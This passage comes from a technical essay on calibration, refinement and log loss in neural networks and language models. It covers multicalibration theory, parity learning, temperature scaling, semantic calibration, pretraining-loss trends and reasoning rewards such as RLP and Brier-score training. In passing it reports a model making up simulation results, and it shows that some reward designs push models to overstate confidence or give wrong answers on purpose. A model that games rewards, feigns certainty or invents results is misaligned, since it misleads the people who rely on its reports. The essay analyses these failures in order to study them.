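for every function in the class. In other words, the residual has almost no correlation with anything the class can compute. If c picks out a group of questions, the predictor must be right on average within that group.

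Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove that networks with the lowest possible loss for their size usually have this property. The proof uses squared loss. If c has correlation β with the residual, adding β·c to the prediction lowers the expected loss by at least β². For predictor A and the rounding clue c, β is 0.3, and adding 0.3·c to A gives B.

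If a network of k nodes can compute c, a predictor needs only k + 2 extra nodes to make this correction. The lowest achievable loss never rises with size and lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by more than α over the next k + 2 nodes for at most (k + 2)/α different sizes. At every other size, an optimal network's residual has no correlation above √α with anything a k-node network can compute. For k = 1,000 and α = 0.0001, correlations above 0.01 can remain at no more than about ten million sizes. The result extends to log loss.

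The guarantee is weak for rare questions, even when a modest circuit could sharpen the hedge. If every question were a multiplication and a 1,000-node circuit could finish it, the correlation of 0.32 would survive at no more than about 10,000 sizes. But if only one question in a thousand is a multiplication, the correlation falls to 0.00032. Ruling out a correlation that small requires an α of about 10⁻⁷, which allows about ten billion exceptional sizes.

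The theorem also applies only to networks that already have nearly the lowest loss for their size. Błasiok and colleagues say that it doesn't cover particular training methods. A fairly small network can compute the parity of 30 bits, so the theorem limits how often an optimal larger network could guess, but gradient descent may never find such a network.

### Ways past a flat region

Training can leave a point where the slope is zero. Real training starts from random weights and uses small batches, so an output weight rarely stays at exactly zero. Once it has moved, the inner weights receive a gradient. In parity problems, moving away from zero helps less, because the slope is tiny almost everywhere.

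Single examples contain information that averaging destroys. Each labelled example of a parity gives one linear equation about which bits are in the subset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how solving these equations finds the subset in polynomial time if all the labels are correct. Abbe and Sandon point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the right algorithm could also reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs. The 2017 theorem therefore doesn't prove that training on one example at a time must fail, but the experiments suggest that ordinary networks don't find this method by themselves.

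Scale helps by giving the network more features that might correlate with the residual. On parities of three bits out of 40, Barak and colleagues found that wider networks learned in fewer steps, but the benefit levelled off. For the parity of an arbitrary subset of 30 bits, the squared correlations between the answer and even a million unrelated features would add up to only about 0.001.

Changing the inputs can help much more. Suppose that 15 bits matter and each bit is +1 in 90% of examples instead of half. A predictor that gives the overall frequency of yes then has a slope of about 0.008 along each relevant bit and zero along each irrelevant one. A curriculum could begin with such inputs and switch to uniform ones once the network had found the relevant bits. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* cites recent cryptographic attacks on the learning with errors problem that used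 specially chosen input distributions to get better gradients.

The most direct remedy is to train on intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. After 20,000 steps of training on only the final answer, the network had learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three. When they also trained it to label each line's slope, it learned the task for three or more images in 2,500 steps.

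Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, break a parity of many bits into a tree of two-bit parities. They prove that if the loss omits the intermediate results, a polynomial number of slightly inaccurate gradients, averaged over a large sample, can be useless. When the loss includes those results and training supplies the correct earlier steps, their simplified one-layer transformer learns any such parity in a single update. Each step then only has to find the right pair, and 30 bits have 435 pairs, compared with about a billion subsets.

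A network can even learn to work out an answer step by step while still guessing when it answers directly. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples wrote out the running parity bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. The transformers soon learned to write out the steps correctly, and did so about a quarter of the time, matching the data. When they answered directly, they were still right only about half the time after about ten million examples. A shallow transformer can represent the direct computation, and with 11 or 12 bits the transformers did eventually learn it. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore attribute the failure at 50 bits to the number of examples required, not to a lack of capacity.

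## How do trained models divide their loss between miscalibration and refinement?

The outcome frequencies of predictors A to D are given, so their two terms can be calculated exactly. For a trained model, researchers have only a finite list of outputs and outcomes. They can easily calculate the average loss from this list, but dividing it into miscalibration and refinement is much harder.

### Why binned estimates are biased

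The traditional method sorts outputs into bands, as Hallenbeck did with his rain forecasts, and compares the average output in each band with how often the answer is yes. Wide bands can hide miscalibration. Suppose a predictor reports 0.45 for cases where the answer is yes 55% of the time, and 0.55 for equally many cases where it is yes 45% of the time. Its miscalibration term is 0.029 bits. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 contains both kinds of case, so its average output and its frequency of yes are both 0.5, and the estimated miscalibration is zero.

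Narrow bands, by contrast, make miscalibration look larger than it is, because each contains few questions. Predictor A is perfectly calibrated, but among ten questions the fraction with the answer yes differs from one half by 12 percentage points on average. Treating that fraction as the true frequency gives an average miscalibration estimate of 0.077 bits. Averaging over many such bands doesn't remove this bias, because divergences are never negative, so the errors can't cancel. With 1,000 questions in a band, the bias is below 0.001 bits.

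Berta and colleagues note that binned estimates can stay wrong even as the data grow, and that this gets worse with more classes. With ten classes, there are 92,378 possible forecasts even if every probability is a multiple of 0.1, so most bins would be empty.

### Estimating refinement by relabelling

Berta and colleagues avoid bins by fitting a simple relabelling rule and measuring the loss that remains. The remaining loss estimates refinement, because the refinement term is the loss after the best possible relabelling. The reduction in loss estimates miscalibration.

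*Temperature scaling*, the method used for neural networks, multiplies every log-probability by the same number β and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For yes/no questions, this multiplies the logit by β. When the predictors favour yes, C's logit is 2.944 and B's is 1.386, so a β of 0.471 turns C's predictions into B's. The loss falls from 0.924 to 0.722 bits, which correctly gives 0.202 bits for C's miscalibration and 0.722 bits for its refinement term.

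Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, so it can hardly fit noise, but it can correct only one kind of error. The earlier predictor perfectly distinguishes two types of input but reports 0.1 where it should report 0.9, and 0.9 where it should report 0.1. The best temperature scaling can do is set β to zero, which turns every output into 0.5 and leaves a loss of 1 bit, while the true refinement term is 0.469 bits. Apart from sampling error, the refinement estimate can therefore be too high but never too low. Isotonic regression, which finds the best relabelling that never reverses the order of two outputs, can correct more kinds of error but fits noise more easily.

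Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling can calibrate a model exactly in a simplified case. The model is linear, and the inputs for yes and no form two equally common bell-shaped clusters, identical except that their centres lie on opposite sides of zero. Two numbers determine the model's loss. Its "expertise level" measures how well its weights line up with the best possible weights, and its "confidence level" measures how large the weights are. Refinement depends only on expertise, and the model is calibrated when the two numbers are equal. Temperature scaling changes only the confidence, so it can make them equal without affecting refinement.

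### Why grouping is harder to estimate

Dividing refinement into its grouping and irreducible parts requires more than the model's outputs. Each photograph or paragraph usually occurs only once in a data set, with one outcome, so nobody can observe its true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proposed an estimator for the grouping term in 2023, but Berta and colleagues consider this term harder to estimate than refinement, because it is hard to keep irreducible loss out of the estimate.

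Extra features can reveal some of the grouping term. If Z is anything computed from the input, then

I(Y;Z|S) ≤ I(Y;X|S)

For predictor B, a second rough clue shows that 0.182 of the 0.722 bits are grouping loss. Someone with only the two clues couldn't tell whether the rest was grouping loss or irreducible loss.

Comparing two models on the same data is easier because they have the same irreducible entropy, so any difference between their refinement terms is a difference in grouping loss.

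### The two terms reach their minima at different times

Networks often train on the same examples many times, and each pass is called an *epoch*. Because a network can eventually start to fit noise, researchers usually keep the version from the epoch with the lowest loss on a separate validation set, which is called *early stopping*. Berta and colleagues tracked miscalibration and refinement while training ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two terms reached their minima at different epochs, and the total loss was lowest at a third.

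This probably happens because once a network separates the training examples well, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. It is then overconfident on new images, even if it is still getting better at telling them apart. Suppose one epoch has a refinement term of 0.30 bits and a miscalibration term of 0.02 bits, and a later epoch has 0.26 and 0.08. Ordinary early stopping keeps the earlier version because its total loss is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.34 for the later one. After recalibration, however, the later version would be better, with a loss of 0.26 bits compared with 0.30.

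Berta and colleagues therefore choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and recalibrate the network from that epoch. They tested this on ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, training each network ten times for 300 epochs on each of three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN). Recalibrating the network chosen by ordinary early stopping improved the test loss significantly, and choosing the epoch by refinement generally improved it further. Choosing by accuracy, which also ignores overconfidence, was less reliable. ResNet-18 reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so correcting miscalibration helped even a network that classified well.

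They also used 196 tabular data sets, each with between 1,000 and 100,000 cases. They trained two types of neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, trying 30 settings for each of five random divisions of the data. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, recalibration usually helped, and so did choosing by refinement. Choosing by accuracy often led to a poor log loss even after recalibration.

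The results were noisier on small or easy data sets. A data set of 1,000 cases leaves only 160 for validation, and the procedure uses those 160 to choose the epoch and settings and to fit β. On easy data sets, the loss is so close to zero that a tiny change can be a large percentage of it.

The two minima can also fall at different points in models other than deep networks. Berta and colleagues show mathematically that in logistic regression with many features, the penalty on large weights that gives the best refinement differs from the one that gives the best calibration.

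### Are language models calibrated about what they mean?

*Base models*, language models trained only to predict text, usually go through a large collection of text about once, so they have less opportunity to become overconfident by repetition. Berta and colleagues cite evidence that such models are approximately calibrated. Further training on a narrower task often worsens their calibration.

Calibration about the next token doesn't guarantee calibration about an answer. A model can answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and its confidence in Paris is the total probability of all these responses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by sampling 50 responses and grouping them by meaning. The largest group's share of the responses is the model's confidence in its most common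 answer. A model is *semantically calibrated* if that answer is right 70% of the time on questions where the share is 70%, and likewise for other shares. This is weaker than full calibration, because it checks only the most common answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues start from the idea that training removes errors that are easy to correct. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probability of every response in the largest group until the group's total was 60% would lower the model's loss by 0.033 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss. They then assume, following Błasiok and colleagues' argument about simple post-processing, that pretraining makes any such improvement that is easy to learn.

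How easily a language model can adjust the probability of a whole answer depends on what it can compute before it starts to write. It can make the adjustment only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. An opening such as "It's" could lead to "Paris" or "Rome", so the right change depends on how likely each opening is to lead to each answer. If the model can already compute these probabilities, a small additional circuit can make the adjustment without determining which answer is correct.

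This argument leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Training that rewards preferred answers may damage this calibration, because it does not minimise a proper loss. Calibration may also fail when a model uses *chain of thought*, writing out its reasoning before the answer, because on a hard problem it can't predict beforehand which answer the reasoning will reach.

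Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, using models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or one sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Since miscalibration was small at every size, most of the difference in log loss between weak and strong base models on these questions probably comes from refinement.

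Many models that were further trained to follow instructions were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral 7B help isolate the cause. The base model and a version further trained to imitate example responses were both trained with log loss, and both were fairly well calibrated. A third version, with additional training on which of two responses people or other models preferred, was significantly miscalibrated.

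Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave something else. Suppose the most common answer makes up 60% of the samples and is right 98% of the time. Using 60% as the probability that it is right gives an expected loss of 0.75 bits, of which 0.61 is miscalibration and 0.14 is refinement. If the model answered without reasoning, and its most common answer had the same 60% share but was right 60% of the time, the expected loss would be 0.97 bits, all of it refinement. In this example, reasoning removes most of the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, but the sampled answers vary too much to reflect that.

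To test their explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen base models to predict, from a grade-school math question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was usually well calibrated. This supports their explanation, though it is still an assumption that what is easy to learn was learned during pretraining.

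### Distance from the exact posterior

Outcomes alone aren't enough to measure a trained model's grouping term, but an experimenter who writes the problem can calculate the true probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using invented worlds in which a language model has to identify a protein. The prompt describes eight classes of protein, the probability of each before any experiment, and how likely each experimental result is for each class. After every experiment, the model reports new probabilities. Filbry and colleagues measure the KL divergence of these probabilities from the exact *posterior*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the same evidence.

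Averaged over many cases, this distance is the expected log loss minus the irreducible entropy, so it equals the miscalibration term plus the grouping term. Suppose there are only two possible proteins, and the evidence always gives one of them a probability of 0.9, favouring each equally often. A model that always reports 0.5 is 0.531 bits from the exact posterior. A model that identifies the likelier protein but gives it a probability of 0.999 is 0.529 bits away. To match the posterior, the first model, which is already calibrated, has to make better use of the evidence, whereas the second only has to report 0.9 instead of 0.999.

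The models in the study seem to have made both kinds of error. Without written reasoning, newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. Weaker models did no better than random guessing. After a few experiments, both groups' probabilities were far from the exact posterior, even though it was simple to calculate. An ideal reasoner that also chose its own experiments gave the true protein a final probability more than 30 percentage points higher than any model's average.

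Switching on reasoning reduced the distance almost to zero for all three models that supported it. Their remaining mistakes were mostly numerical slips. The prompt already contained everything needed to calculate the posterior, so the improvement came from computation, not new facts. The models chose their own experiments, so the evidence could differ between runs with and without reasoning. For any given evidence, though, reducing the distance lowers the expected log loss by the same amount.

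A harder version had no simple exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method to use, but without a way to run code it sometimes made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and the distance fell close to zero.

Researchers could separate miscalibration from grouping in these results by collecting cases with similar reports and averaging their exact posteriors. This would be less noisy than counting outcomes, but it would need many more than the study's 40 runs per model. The method would not work for the study's other task, a game of 20 Questions about animals, because the reference posterior there came from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was. The distance from that posterior therefore measured whether the model was consistent with itself, not whether it was right.

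A language model's probabilities can also depend on how someone asks for them, so an estimate of its calibration applies to one way of asking. When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers broke a basic rule of probability, such as the requirement to add up to 1, in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30.

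### What falling pretraining loss can show

In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives several of the figures, in nats. The table converts them to bits and to the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Average probability |
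|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The chart covers 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in their training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats (0.032 bits) per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats (0.225 bits) per year afterwards.

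Most of this fall is probably refinement. The loss fell by 0.22 bits per token from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. For miscalibration to explain all of that, GPT-4's miscalibration term would have to be at least 0.22 bits. That is slightly more than the term for predictor C, which gives 95% to answers that are right 80% of the time. Base models in other tests were much better calibrated than that. This is an inference, because OpenAI published only the total loss, and most of the evidence on calibration comes from question answering rather than code.

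The test text stays the same, so its irreducible entropy does too, and any fall in refinement must come from the grouping term. The later models distinguish between contexts that the earlier ones treated alike. They may do this by calculating more, for example by following a variable through a program. They may also have learned more facts, such as the names of functions in a popular software library. Both lower the grouping term, and the total loss isn't enough to tell them apart.

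The data also don't show how much computation each model uses per token. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka writes that he would like to see it plotted against training compute. That wouldn't show computation per token either, because training on more text increases the total without changing how much a model computes for each prediction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Models built on base models with lower loss tend to be better at tasks when they can't write out their reasoning. This could mean that they calculate more within each token, or that they know more and have less to calculate. The post also mentions a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and so does more computation per token without more parameters.

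The sudden acceleration may have several explanations. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it. The test sample is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new method divides the same text into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, the loss for equally good predictions rises from 0.91 to 1.01 nats per token. It is unclear whether the chart corrects for this.

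Pretraining loss doesn't measure any computation that a model does by writing. The model only predicts the next token of an existing text, and according to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain of thought doesn't reduce perplexity. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason before it answers. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

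Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress of this kind does not show up in the loss. Among reasoning models with public parameters, capability at a fixed base-model loss rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' private models. The loss of OpenAI's models suddenly fell faster while broader measures of capability kept to their earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens.

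## What happens when training pays for extra reasoning directly?

Pretraining doesn't reward a language model for writing out a calculation before it predicts the next word. Some newer methods let the model write a thought first, then reward the thought according to how much it raises the log-probability of the real text.

### Quiet-STaR and RLP

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B on web text with this procedure:

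1. At each position in the text, the model writes several short thoughts, for example of 12 tokens each.
2. It predicts the text that follows both with and without each thought. A small added network, the mixing head, decides how much weight each prediction gets.
3. A thought's score is the log-probability that the mixed prediction gives to the next few real tokens, minus the average for all the thoughts at that position. Training makes thoughts with positive scores more likely and ignores the others.

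The score therefore compares each thought with other thoughts rather than with no thought. Zelikman and colleagues also tried using the difference between the losses with and without a thought. This worked well, but accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points lower on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and 3 points lower on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions).

Training on mathematical web pages with the main method raised accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without any training on either task. Training on more general web text raised accuracy less, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

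The mixing head can block learning. If it gives thoughts no weight, even a perfect thought gets no reward, just as a circuit with an output weight of zero gets no gradient. Removing the mixing head and always predicting from the thought didn't work either, because the model quickly learned to ignore the thought.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, allow much longer thoughts, of up to 2,048 tokens, but save computation by choosing only one random token per document to think about. If c is the thought and x is the token that actually comes next, the reward is

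r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here p is the model's prediction after the thought, and p̄ is the prediction of a second network that predicts without a thought. The second network is a lagging copy of the model, and moves 0.1% of the way towards it after each training step. The model generates 16 thoughts for the chosen token, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training doesn't use the ordinary next-token loss.

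If the copy answers multiplication questions as predictor B does and the thought finishes the calculation, the average reward is 0.722 bits, which is the information gain from finishing it.

### Where the reward departs from information gain

Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the fall in expected log loss from the copy's prediction to the prediction after the thought. If the step loses no information, this fall equals the information gain minus any rise in miscalibration. The gain is measured against what the copy had worked out, not against everything the context contains. The model writes its thought without seeing the next token, so someone who could make full use of the context would learn nothing new from the thought.

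A thought can also be rewarded for only correcting miscalibration. If the copy were overconfident like predictor C, a thought that only lowered its probability from 0.95 to 0.8 would receive an average reward of 0.202 bits. The overconfident hasty predictor would have an average reward of −0.276 bits relative to B.

Scoring sampled attempts one at a time can also give a higher loss than averaging their predictions first. Suppose that 90% of a model's attempts at any question reach the right answer, and that the model always assigns probability 0.999 to the answer it reached. Scored one attempt at a time, its average loss is 0.998 bits. Averaging the predictions from many attempts would put about 0.9 on the right answer, for a loss of 0.153 bits. RLP scores thoughts one at a time, so its average reward can understate how much the thoughts improve the prediction when combined, but Hatamizadeh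 and colleagues prove that it never overstates the improvement.

The no-thought baseline matters less than the formula suggests, because the copy's prediction is the same for all 16 thoughts about a token and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts their average reward. RLP therefore compares thoughts only with each other, as Quiet-STaR does. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four thoughts whose rewards are −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. All four are worse than not thinking, but training makes the last one more likely. They point out that this still improves the average reward. However, the model learns which thoughts to write without learning whether thinking is worthwhile.

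They also tested copies that followed the model at different speeds, and average accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 39.5%. If the baseline cancels out, its speed shouldn't matter, so this small difference may be chance variation between training runs.

### What RLP achieved

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. The model's average score on maths and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. In a separate comparison with roughly equal computation, RLP on 170 million tokens gave a score of 43.4%, while ordinary training on 6 billion gave 38.0%.

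Later training would have supplied much of RLP's initial gain anyway. On a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, RLP raised the average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. After both versions had the same further training in reasoning, the version with RLP scored 68.1% and the version without it scored 65.3%.

The permitted length of the thoughts made the largest difference in the RLP experiments:

| Maximum length in tokens | Average accuracy |
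|---|---|
| No RLP | 34.0% |
| 64 | 11.5% |
| 512 | 24.7% |
| 1,024 | 38.9% |
| 2,048 | 42.2% |
| 4,096 | 42.2% |

With reasoning limited to 512 tokens or fewer, RLP left the model worse than before, perhaps because the model learned to cut its reasoning short on the tests too. Doubling the limit from 512 to 1,024 added 14 points, but doubling it from 2,048 to 4,096 added almost nothing.

Compared with the original model, RLP also lowered log loss by 0.29 bits per token on reasoning data and 0.39 on Wikipedia text. The comparison wasn't with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from thinking.

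### Rewarding the log-probability of an answer

A closely related method rewards a thought by the log-probability the model then gives to a known answer, instead of to the next token. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rewarding the answer's probability and with the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On maths problems with short answers, the log-probability reward gave similar or better accuracy than the usual reward and a much lower log loss.

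On long answers such as proofs, only the log-probability reward remained usable. The chance of reproducing a whole proof exactly is tiny. A thought that raises that chance from one in a billion to one in a million adds almost nothing to the average probability, but it raises the log-probability by about 10 bits. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the same kind of reward because a right-or-wrong score gives little guidance.

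However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the thoughts got shorter at the start of training in every setting they tried. The thoughts grew longer again on maths problems, but they stayed very short on tasks with long answers, where the models did about as well as models trained to answer without thinking. Extra rewards for length stopped the thoughts from shrinking but made performance worse. One possible reason for the shortening is that this training also adjusts the model directly to predict the answer, which can lower the loss even when the thoughts are useless. RLP omits this direct adjustment.

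*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages until it can predict without writing thoughts, which makes it faster to use. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) inserts thoughts into pretraining text and rewards them according to a stronger model's judgment of how useful they are. That judgment is not a proper scoring rule, so the reward doesn't guarantee honest probabilities.

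### Charging for each step

Quiet-STaR and RLP limit the length of a thought but don't penalise each token. An older line of work adds a penalty for computation to the training loss. *Looped World Models* (2026) traces it to Graves, who introduced adaptive computation time for recurrent networks in 2016. The network can update its state several times for each item in a sequence. After each update it produces a halting value, and it stops when these values add up to nearly 1. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty that grows with the number of updates.

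PonderNet, from 2021, gives the network a probability λₙ of stopping at step n if it has got that far. The overall probability of stopping there is pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)…(1 − λₙ₋₁). If Lₙ is the loss of the prediction after n steps, training minimises

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + β·D(p‖g)

where g is a chosen distribution over the number of steps, and β sets the penalty for departing from it. Every step at which the network might stop has its own loss, so the network has a reason to make a good prediction even when its computation is unfinished.

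Looped transformers can also vary their number of steps. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) describes the Ouro family of looped language models, in which a learned gate estimates after each pass through the layers whether the model should stop processing a token.

A model stopped partway through its computation won't necessarily express calibrated uncertainty. *CHASE* (2026) describes looped models whose training scored only the prediction after the final pass. More passes generally lowered the loss, but stopping one of these models early raised its loss sharply. The best number of passes also differed between tasks, so the number with the lowest loss on text was not always the most useful.

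### Which questions gain from more steps

*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) tested two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, on GSM8K. For any given average number of passes, both were more accurate when they could use more passes on some tokens than on others. The Ouro paper, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), reports that on most questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the model came close to its best accuracy after an intermediate number of passes, and only a minority needed all four.

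In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), gates learned to stop earlier on easy examples and later on hard ones. But training the gates together with the rest of the network made the early predictions on hard examples worse than in models trained with a fixed distribution of stopping times. Running more steps on hard examples is therefore not enough if the steps themselves become less useful.

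Quiet-STaR shows the same pattern within ordinary text. Zelikman and colleagues found that thoughts made little difference to most tokens but greatly improved the prediction of a small fraction of hard ones. They give "the person is run-" as an easy case, since the next token is almost certainly "ing". If a calibrated model already gives "ing" a probability of 0.99, further thought can lower the average loss by at most 0.081 bits.

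The thoughts seemed to help most with things like the name of a theorem or the next step in a proof, where the model could recall or work out something relevant.

### Why a correctness reward allows overconfidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This can encourage reasoning without rewarding it directly. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined groups of five answers from Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without extended thinking. Within a group, correct answers ranked 3 percentile points higher than wrong ones on a measure of how closely they resembled the thinking mode. A single training step on these answers moved the model towards that mode.

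Now suppose that a model's reasoning leaves two possible answers, with chances of 80% and 20%. If it gives the likelier answer with probability q, its expected reward is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

An honest q of 0.8 has an expected reward of 0.68, while a q of 1 has an expected reward of 0.8. Apart from its sign, this rule is the same as penalising the distance between a forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. The reward therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards false certainty, which probably helps to explain the high log loss that Kwiatkowski and colleagues found after this kind of training.

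Finishing the calculation would raise the reward to 1, so training does reward refinement, but only when the new information changes the answer. If the model also states its confidence in words, the reward is the same whether it claims 80% or 99%.

### Adding a Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the stated confidence count. Their model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states a confidence q. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

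a − (q − a)²

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The first term rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Moving from B's 0.8 to D's certainty raises the reward from 0.64 to 1.

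Log loss doesn't work in place of the Brier score here. With log loss in bits, an answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p − H(p) if the model states that probability honestly. At p = 0.7, the reward is 0.7 − 0.881 = −0.181, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. The model would therefore get a higher reward by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 77% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness would lower this threshold but never remove it, because log loss has no upper limit. The problem arises because the model chooses the answer whose correctness it then predicts. Log loss is safe in RLP because the text fixes the token in advance.

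Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model couldn't always know the answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. The last column averages this error over six other data sets.

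| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The middle row matches a model that always reports 100% confidence. With an accuracy of 63%, such a model would have a Brier score and a calibration error of exactly 0.37. Reporting 63% confidence for every answer instead would lower the Brier score to 0.233. So about 0.14 of the 0.16 improvement from adding the Brier reward could have come from removing overconfidence alone. The other 0.02 or so came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

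The reward reduced calibration error more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty did. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while its responses grew from 92 to 224 tokens. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 without the analysis, using 113 tokens. Adding the analysis lowered the error to 0.03 but more than doubled the length. On unfamiliar data sets, the Brier-trained model's calibration error was still 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

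### Confidence after long reasoning

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that giving small models more room to reason could raise their confidence more than their accuracy, making their confidence less reliable. The tests used problems designed to mislead a reasoner, and the paper doesn't claim the result holds generally.

The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. In most cases, reasoning worsened the calibration of the probabilities that the models gave to their own answers. For one model on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But when researchers measured confidence as the share of repeated samples that agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 combinations of model and data set that allowed a comparison.

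A likely explanation is that a model usually settles on an answer while it is reasoning. When it writes the answer down, it is only repeating its conclusion, so the probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani and colleagues explain the poor calibration of answer probabilities in their tests this way. Repeated samples include different lines of reasoning, so they can show that another attempt would have ended differently. But confidence based on agreement between samples can be too low, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' maths tests. It also takes more computation, since the model has to reason through each question many times to produce one probability.

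## Would a predictor built for honest probabilities hedge or compute further?

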